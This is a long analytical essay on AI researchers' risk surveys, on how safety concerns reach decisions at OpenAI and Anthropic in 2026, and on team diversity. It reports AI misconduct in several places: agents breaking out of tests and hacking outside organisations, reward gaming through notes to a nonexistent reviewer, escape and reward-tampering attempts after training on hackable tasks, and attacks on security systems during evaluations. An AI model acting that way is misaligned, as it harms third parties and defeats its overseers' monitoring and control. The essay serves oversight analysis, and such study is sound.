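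Both surveys also reach few of the people who build the most capable systems. AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences it draws respondents from. More than three-quarters of the London respondents worked outside companies and government. The surveys are therefore a better guide to opinion across AI research than to opinion inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

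Older surveys are mostly of historical interest. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey of 296 researchers who had presented at two leading conferences. The researchers seemed optimistic about AI's effect on humanity, and their forecasts for human-level AI barely differed from those of 2016. But they answered three years before ChatGPT. In AI Impacts' surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task moved only from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in the 2022 survey, then to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

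### Why both results can be true

AI Impacts' latest survey also asked researchers how much concern various developments over the next thirty years deserve, and the answers look much like those from London. According to Portfolio, 83% thought the easier spread of false information, such as fake videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals, though half of the researchers gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance.

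A person's greatest worry depends on how certain and how close a harm is, as well as on how bad it would be. A researcher might be sure that AI will spread lies at the next election and also see a 10% chance of catastrophe this century. If asked for one worry, she may honestly write "misinformation", because it is already happening and her relatives fall for it, and still honestly write 10% when asked for the probability of catastrophe.

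If the two surveys sampled people with similar views, many researchers must think catastrophe fairly likely but name a different worry first. In one survey, 51% gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, while in the other, 3.4% named existential risk. At most one in fifteen of those who think catastrophe fairly likely would therefore name it first. Counting all five categories of worry about highly capable systems raises that limit to about one in four.

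This raises doubt about how seriously researchers mean their probabilities. A 10% chance that everybody dies means 800 million expected deaths, far more than any plausible toll from misinformation, so a researcher who ranked dangers by expected harm would put extinction first. Some respondents may have been thinking of disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. Others may not rank their worries by expected harm, or may have written down 10% without thinking through what it implies. Each explanation probably applies to some respondents, which is one more reason not to treat the 10% as a settled belief.

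Experts who ranked many dangers at once produced a similar pattern. In late 2025, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 researchers, policy advisers and other specialists to assess 24 risks. They answered anonymously in three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if AI development carried on as usual. These probabilities are not comparable with those from AI Impacts, because a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, a much lower bar than extinction. When each expert picked three top concerns, even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

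In the most recent poll, the online publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers both kinds of question from 1 to 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, ahead of economic and political upheaval at 28.2%, with alignment further behind. But more than four in ten gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. The sample is tiny, but the results repeat the pattern of the large surveys more than two years after the London one.

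The poll may also show growing support for slowing AI development. Nearly 40% of the 103 researchers wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted to suspend it. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred a slower pace and 34% a faster one. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, which could well have changed some minds. But the polls worded the question differently and recruited respondents differently, so a difference of this size is only weak evidence of a change.

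### Which groups worry more

The differences between researchers and the public are larger than most differences among researchers. The first row of this table comes from a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio quotes. O'Donovan and colleagues report the other rows.

| Groups | View | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts and the American public | AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 56% and 17% |
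| AI researchers and the British public | The risks of AI outweigh the benefits | 9% and 28% |
| Researchers who think AGI inevitable and those who do not | Existential risk or alignment is the greatest worry | 5% and 1% |
| The same two groups | Hype is the greatest worry | 2% and 10% |
| Female and male researchers | Bias is the greatest worry | 8% and 4% |
| Company and other researchers | Hype is the greatest worry | 7% and 4% |
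| Company and other researchers | Jobs are the greatest worry | 9% and 7% |

AI researchers differ from the public mainly in expecting more good from AI, and many also expect a good deal of harm. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), which grouped people by how they saw both risks and benefits. About 41% of the scientists saw a lot of both, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, even among those who expected more harm than good, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

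The largest relative difference among researchers was between those who think AGI is inevitable and those who don't. Those who think it inevitable were about five times as likely to name existential risk or alignment, which makes sense because people who think AGI may never come have little reason to fear it. But 95% of those who think it inevitable still named something else. The survey also did not define AGI, so researchers who disagreed about whether it is inevitable may have had different systems in mind.

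The gender difference is smaller, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size. If women and men in a group of 100 researchers answered as they did in the survey, raising the number of women from 18 to 50 would add only one or two people whose greatest worry was bias. However, the question records only what comes to mind first, and someone who puts bias second may be just as quick to spot it. Women also agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, although almost all the men agreed too. These answers don't show whether women choose different research topics.

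Researchers in companies and universities seem to hold similar views on most questions. Those in companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI, and almost none named AI's effect on the environment, compared with 2% at universities. But 43% of company researchers wanted AI companies to get explicit permission before training on someone's text or images, close to the 47% among academics. Both groups were similarly concerned about AI's effects on different social groups. The team tested many such differences, and some would meet its threshold for statistical significance by chance, so the two-point gap on jobs deserves little weight.

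Differences by region are the hardest to judge. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference between researchers in Britain and those elsewhere, but that is little evidence about whether Chinese and American researchers agree. The survey was only in English, and about one respondent in twelve worked in China.

### Whether knowledge produces concern

People who work on AI safety often suspect that their colleagues are unworried because they have never encountered the arguments for concern. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning. Most of the 1,090 people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He also invited doctoral students, personal contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey.

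Field asked respondents how well they knew several ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the term. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and 58% had at most heard of it. The alignment problem was more familiar, but a third knew little or nothing about it.

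Despite their unfamiliarity, about 77% agreed with the general claim that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample seems to have agreed with both statements. They may have meant that a responsible engineer should think about a danger even if newspapers exaggerate it.

Respondents who knew more about AI safety were slightly more worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so the two shared about 5% of their variation. Field concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong, but this correlation does not support that. Some of his comparisons show larger differences. For example, only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI,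 compared with 41% of the others. But few respondents knew the idea well, and the 15% represents about four people.

The safety researchers in the sample probably account for a good part of the link. There were at most ten of them, but they knew the terms and were very worried. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.57 for agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

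Even a strong correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and worrying about AI would not show which came first. Learning about the concept might make a researcher worry, but a researcher who already worries is more likely to read about the subject, take a job in it and pick up its vocabulary. Both could also follow from an earlier belief that AGI is coming, since that belief gives a researcher reason to worry and to read about the subject.

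Field's survey included an experiment that could in principle separate these explanations. He gave each respondent one of four short texts at random and asked for their views before and after reading it. Three of the texts warned about technology: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Random assignment meant that any later difference between the groups would be due to the texts.

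Concern rose slightly, but Field could not distinguish the effect of the warnings from chance. Only 87 people finished the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. It also tested just a few minutes' reading, which is little evidence of how a month with the technical papers would affect a researcher.

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer effect on a very different audience. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent 13 minutes presenting the case in his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares asked 89 people the same questions before and after the event. The respondents' average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies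 carry on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The change depended on how much people had already heard:

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

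This is roughly what one would expect if people respond to new arguments and have already accounted for the ones they know. The two "experts" who lowered their estimates are too few to show that experts find the case unconvincing.

The Harvard result is weak evidence about AI researchers. Only eight of the 89 people were faculty members or academic researchers. The audience chose to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and started with estimates far above those in any survey of researchers. Soares gave the talk and helped write the report on it. He and Kestin had no comparison group, such as people who heard a talk on another subject. The audience answered right after hearing a persuasive speaker, and some may have wanted to please him. Nobody knows what they thought a month later.

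Before the talk, attendees who had heard a great deal about the danger gave estimates no higher than those who had heard little. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge produces concern, because most people who have heard little about the danger and don't worry about it would have stayed at home.

Learning about safety probably makes researchers more worried, and worry probably leads them to learn more. A good speaker can make newcomers more worried, at least for an evening, but no study here shows that researchers who have thought about AI for years would worry more if they read more about safety. To find out whether the learning or the worry comes first, somebody would have to survey the same researchers repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues did this for forecasts in 2019, when they resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey.

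### From worry to work

In AI Impacts' latest survey, 72% of researchers wanted more or much more research on AI safety. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey of 475 members of an AI association, in which 77% prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI. Two-thirds of O'Donovan and colleagues' own respondents thought that people who create AI systems should be accountable for what those systems do.

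None of this shows what the respondents do at work. Safety papers were still a small minority at the leading conferences in 2025. A researcher can want more safety research but expect others to do it, perhaps because her grant is for medical imaging or her employer sells advertising. A lack of projects is unlikely to be the obstacle. In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), 52 of 53 specialists rated at least one research area as both important and likely to advance with another $10 million over two years.

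The same worry can also lead to opposite decisions. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026 with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and stays because he believes his work directly reduces it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, so the interviews can't show how often concern leads researchers to stay or leave. Measuring that would require matching researchers' survey answers with the papers they later write and the jobs they later take or leave.

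## How concern for safety reaches decisions in AI companies

A researcher's concern about safety affects an AI system only when someone with authority acts on it. In a company, someone usually has to notice a hazard, report it, get the staff and computing power to study it, produce a result, and take that result to someone who can delay or change the system.

### Where the five steps fail

People miss hazards when their attention is elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It already monitored its models, but it admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest.

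A safety concern can go unaddressed because an employee keeps quiet to protect her job, or because the person who receives a report dismisses it. Some of the tasks that companies use for reward-based training have faults that let a model earn its reward by cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated monitors flagged such tasks at the company, but human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

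Anthropic also ran short of people and tools to deal with the warnings. By spring 2026 it was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them. A person had to make a decision on every flagged task, so better detection made the queue longer.

Even a well-funded study may end without a clear answer. Since no test can rule out a dangerous ability, a manager who wants to release a model can often say truthfully that nobody has shown it to be dangerous. A clear result doesn't help if it goes to someone who can't stop the work. OpenAI addressed both problems in August 2026 with a rule about its most serious alerts. The safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that such an alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

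If each of the five steps succeeds four times out of five, only about a third of hazards lead to a decision. Noticing every hazard would raise that to just 41%. The calculation assumes the steps are independent, but they aren't: a boss who ignores warnings may also refuse to pay for studies. Still, it helps explain why researchers' worries are a poor guide to what their employers do.

### The Challenger launch

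The best-documented case of people who worried about safety but lacked the authority to act on it comes from spaceflight. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned his managers in a memo that the rubber seals in the rockets' joints could fail and kill the crew. He asked for a team to work on the problem. Thiokol set one up, but its members soon complained that they couldn't get the help they needed.

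On a call with NASA on 27 January 1986, the evening before the shuttle Challenger was due to fly, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier launch. NASA managers objected. During a break in the call, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers approved the launch over the engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

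The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the senior officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the engineers' objections. The engineers were right, and the commission found that the evidence for their case was stronger than they had shown that evening. The discussion of temperature had centred on flights with damaged seals, which showed no obvious pattern. When the commission included flights without damage, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above.

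For years before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers saw seals come back damaged from successful flights, and each time they classed the damage as acceptable. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance and rejected the popular account that managers had knowingly broken the rules.

AI companies could easily do the same with bad behaviour that has so far been harmless. Anthropic blames its own incidents of summer 2026 partly on two faults in its models: they explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they would do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier reports and was trying to reduce such behaviour, but it evidently did not treat either fault as a reason to stop the tests.

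### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than humans. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. Few researchers worried about safety get leaders this senior or a public promise this large.

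Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it the promised share. The pledge covered four years but didn't say how much the team would get each year, so if OpenAI had fallen behind after ten months, outsiders couldn't have proved it.

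The team produced research, including a study of whether a weak model can supervise a much stronger one, but it did not control the computers. Even formal authority might not have been enough. In November 2023 Sutskever and three other board members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. He returned within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of neglecting safety, but its failure to make the dismissal last suggests that it would also have struggled to halt a popular product.

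OpenAI's later safety organisation is harder to judge from outside. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that leaders for each type of risk now report to its head of safety. Spreading safety staff across a company can bring them closer to model development, but it can also leave nobody with enough influence to stop it.

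Managers would find it harder to put off devoting computing power to the new monitoring. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, a separate figure from the 20% in the 2023 pledge. OpenAI requires the monitoring for whole classes of work, so a team can't run its experiment first and add the monitoring later.

### Slowing down in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. According to Security Careers Help, a website summarising a report in Time, the company instead promised to be more open about risks, to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development only if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe significant.

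There is a reasonable case for the change, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, as in the race model. But Anthropic judges both conditions itself, and a company in second place could carry on no matter how dangerous it thought its model was. Anthropic also began publishing safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes many of them as needing large efforts across departments, so a public goal may help safety staff get cooperation from colleagues who don't report to them.

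Over the rest of the year, both companies nevertheless slowed down several times. The reasons in this table are the companies' own.

| 2026 | Company | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Threw away three days of training | The model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to practice tasks for about a month | Faults were outpacing checks |
| July and August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident, and a new model's possible hacking ability |
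| July and August | Anthropic | Paused outside hacking tests, and higher-risk training for several weeks | Its models had entered real organisations' systems during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models until 1 October | A model in training had gained limited internet access |
| September | OpenAI | Put off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It needed more time to meet its safety criteria |
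| November | Anthropic | Delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment |

### What caused the decisions

Incidents triggered several of the pauses. OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately after the Hugging Face attack. Its September pause, the second in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, also followed a failure. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. That pause was probably already under way when the report came out.

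But OpenAI slowed down in August for a second reason, which owes more to earlier concern about safety. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its model Astra had "critical" hacking ability. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, then required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. Staff who worried about such a model years earlier had helped create a rule, so their successors didn't have to win the whole argument again as a release date approached. OpenAI wrote the rule and can change it, but in this case the rule delayed a product.

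OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the model reached the critical level. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August under stricter security requirements, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold.

Anthropic's decisions in February and April came before the summer's incidents. In February its researchers saw a model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had apparently learned to please a judge instead of doing the work. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the practice tasks. In that case concern seems to have passed through all five steps without outside pressure.

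The April freeze was much more disruptive. Anthropic rebuilt its system for practice tasks and flagged over 10% of them for repair. Separately, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Anthropic described this work only after its models' behaviour had embarrassed it, when it had good reason to show that it had already been careful. However, it also admitted in the same account that the effort overlooked tests run by outside organisations, where the July incidents happened.

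More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow development of the most advanced AI if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter.

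It is doubtful that the letter caused the pauses. The incidents prompted the letter, and OpenAI began restricting its research as soon as it learned of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave other reasons for its pause, and Anthropic mentioned the letter only when discussing coordination between companies. The commentator known as Roon, who is widely believed to work at OpenAI, hailed the pauses as a possible success for the letter but still hoped that companies would act before losing control next time. Chief executives and chief scientists also supported the letter, so it is weak evidence that junior staff forced their leaders to act. The letter may have made the pauses easier to defend to investors.

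Employees can also influence companies by choosing where to work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. Their praise would then exaggerate how much they care about the practice, though rival companies could still respond to it.

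GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of staff concern affecting a product. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the release over worries its own researchers had voiced. About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI may have fixed the problem in that time or merely grown impatient.

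### The November delay

Anthropic's November delay is a better test of whether concern alone is enough, because Amodei said no incident had caused it. He announced it on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The delay freed people to work on safety, security and monitoring. Dozens of engineers had already moved to that work from making models more capable, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

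The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that the products already earning money arrived on schedule. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, had similarly complained that Anthropic's decision to keep a model from the public supported the company's "safety first" image while making independent checks harder.

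But publicity probably doesn't fully explain the delay. Tech Trenches also found the delay in the prospectus of 26 October, where Anthropic listed it among the risks to investors. False statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the delay was probably real. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, though the delay doesn't seem to have hurt the share price much.

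Another of Amodei's measures suggests how far a company will go for safety when it acts alone. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei, its chief executive, recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

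The law probably played a smaller part. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that when Anthropic resumed its outside tests in August, the American government was arranging voluntary cybersecurity tests and European regulators were in talks with both companies. None of this obliged the companies to pause, though fear of stricter laws may have encouraged them to.

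Incidents mostly explain when the companies stopped, but earlier safety work affected how they could respond to a failure. OpenAI took a week to learn of the July attack. It extended its monitoring in August, and a monitor then caught the September problem, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI has since introduced a central control that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Two incidents are too few to measure an improvement, but they suggest that a company can get better at noticing hazards within a few months if it spends enough on it.

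Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. A company that slows down only after an incident is assuming that it can survive its first serious failure.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators could make such decisions easier to verify. Amodei admitted in September that Anthropic's long safety reports had an obvious limit, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, office space, company computers and access similar to its own risk staff's.

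Under the terms described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined details. METR may publicly question a removal without revealing what was removed. Evaluators with the lowest level of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need approval to publish.

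Outside evaluation helps most with noticing and reporting hazards. METR's staff have less reason than Anthropic's to worry about promotion, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and according to CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI originally wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish.

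In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. A company calling for a slower pace might have preferred to leave that out, but the finding could also support Amodei's case for regulation, so it isn't proof of METR's independence. METR can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. Amodei wants a law that would require tests by the government or licensed organisations and let a regulator block models that are too dangerous.

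### Grading companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, which compares AI companies. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire that some companies did not answer. A panel of eight experts then graded eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very capable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five got a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

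The index is more useful for comparing what companies promise and disclose than for judging what happens inside them, because a company may get a poor grade despite good unpublished practices, or a good grade because of impressive documents. Google DeepMind complained that an edition from earlier in 2025 did not take all of the company's safety work into account. The Institute campaigns and also chose the questions, so there is good reason to look at the separate areas as well as the overall grade, though its campaigning doesn't invalidate the experts' grades.

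In 2026, models from both companies at the top of the list broke into other organisations' systems. These incidents don't necessarily discredit the grades. KTVU lists similar ones at Google and Meta, and reports that Google disclosed its own only after the Wall Street Journal asked. A simple count of incidents could also penalise companies for searching their records thoroughly, since they will find more than companies that don't. Anthropic, for example, found its first three after checking 141,000 test runs.

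### Whether more safety work makes safer systems

A concern can pass through all five steps and still produce work that does little for safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined one way this happens. The team combined many language models' results on ordinary tests into one score for general capability, then calculated how closely this score matched the models' results on safety tests. For many safety tests, including a well-known test of truthfulness, the match was close. A company could therefore make its next model bigger and report the better score as progress on safety. Other tests gave different results. For example, more capable models scored as less safe on a test for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, because they had more of it.

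A safety score that rises with capability can still measure something valuable: if more capable models really tell fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. But that improvement would have happened without the safety team's work, so it isn't evidence that the team achieved anything. Judging the team's work requires comparing similar models with and without it.

Anthropic did something close to this in 2026, when it trained one of its larger models on 80 real practice tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its test environment, attacked other simulated systems and interfered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several models that Anthropic had already released misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that faulty practice tasks can make a model more dangerous.

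It is weaker evidence of how much the April clean-up helped. Anthropic deliberately concentrated the faults for the experiment, used another AI model to simulate the results of the model's actions, and was studying its own product. Anthropic's released models had also been through earlier safety work, and some of them still caused the July incidents.

OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. It reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, while the newer Astra never did. Astra is also much better at hacking, so its better behaviour does not simply reflect a lack of skill. But OpenAI designed the test with a known incident in mind, and a more capable model may be better at recognising such a test. Weeks later OpenAI postponed the successor, GPT-6.1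 Astra, so good results for one model evidently did not guarantee that the next would be ready.

Systems can also become more dangerous while safety work succeeds, if their abilities grow faster than the safeguards. If METR's estimate is right and Anthropic's six-week delay stopped all progress, Anthropic would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in a full year at its earlier speed. The real figure would be higher, because smaller experiments continued during the delay.

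## How a team's make-up could change what it notices

Someone in a company has to notice a hazard before anyone can report it or stop a release. A mixed team might notice more than a uniform one because its members know different things, make different mistakes, look for answers in different ways, see society from different positions, or argue more. These are theories, and each applies only under certain conditions.

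### Different knowledge

The simplest possibility is that one member knows something the others don't. In an invented example, a speech-recognition system fails on a dialect. Team members who don't speak the dialect (type A) each have a 10% chance of noticing the failure, while those who grew up with it (type B) each have a 60% chance.

The probability that all five members of a team of As miss the failure is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With three As and two Bs, it is 0.9³ × 0.4², or 12%. Most of the improvement comes from the first B, since replacing just one A with a B lowers the probability to 26%.

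Multiplying the probabilities like this is correct only if the members notice or miss the failure independently, but real colleagues read the same test reports and work to the same deadlines. The next table keeps each person's chance at 10% or 60% and links those chances in different ways.

| How the members' chances are linked | Five As miss the failure | Three As and two Bs miss it |
|---|---|---|
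| Not at all | 59% | 12% |
| A third of the time, nobody looks | 63% | 34% |
| Members of the same type always notice or miss it together | 90% | 36% |
| The same, and Bs also notice whatever As notice | 90% | 40% |

The mixed team does better in every row, but when members' chances of noticing the failure are linked, it still misses the failure at least a third of the time. For example, if nobody tests the speech system in a given week, having two dialect speakers on the team doesn't help.

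The example also uses a failure that Bs are good at noticing. If As had a 60% chance of noticing it and Bs a 10% chance, five As would miss it 1% of the time and the mixed team 5%. The difference is small because the mixed team's three As would usually notice the failure without help. In the independent case, the uniform team would do better overall only if failures that As are better at noticing were more than eleven times as common as those that Bs are better at noticing.

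Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, compares this sort of benefit to a portfolio of shares. Page (2007) explains in *Making the Difference* that a firm with varied employees probably has someone who can deal with whatever happens. But the knowledge has to be relevant. In Page's example, thinking about the weight of a car's parts will probably help an engineer find ways to save fuel, but thinking about their colour probably won't.

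### Mistakes that cancel out

Safety staff also have to estimate things like how often users will get round a safeguard. Averaging several people's guesses helps when some are too high and others too low, but much less when they tend to err in the same direction.

The usual measure of how widely errors scatter is the variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean. Suppose that *n* people each make a judgment with variance *s*², and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *c*. The variance of their average judgment is then

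(*s*²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

With *s* = 10, one person's judgment has a variance of 100. Averaging two people's judgments lowers the variance to 80 if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, or to 60 if the correlation is 0.2. Adding the less similar colleague therefore reduces the variance twice as much, although both colleagues are equally accurate on their own.

Adding people of the same kind can't make up the difference. As the team grows, the variance falls toward *s*²*c* but never below it. With a correlation of 0.6, that limit is 60, so two people with a correlation of 0.2 do as well as an unlimited number of people with a correlation of 0.6.

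This works only if the less similar colleague is nearly as accurate. If her *s* is 13 instead of 10, and the team gives both judgments equal weight, the variance goes back up to about 80. The formula also leaves out any bias that everybody shares, such as a whole profession's overconfidence. People who work separately don't necessarily make different mistakes, as experiments with programmers have shown.

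Page's diversity prediction theorem applies similar reasoning to a single question. In the theorem, diversity means the variance of the members' guesses around their average. The squared error of that average guess equals the members' average squared error minus this diversity. In the examples below, two people guess a number whose true value is 50.

| Guesses | Average squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the group's guess |
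|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 46 | 58 | 9 | 49 |
| 40 and 56 | 68 | 64 | 4 |
| 40 and 80 | 500 | 400 | 100 |

In Farrell's interview *Diversity isn't just about justice*, Page calls the gap between the group's error and its members' average error a bonus from diversity. The bonus is real, since the theorem is simple algebra and holds for any set of guesses, but it compares the group with its average member rather than its best. In the first row, the person who guessed 46 was off by 4, while the group was off by 7.

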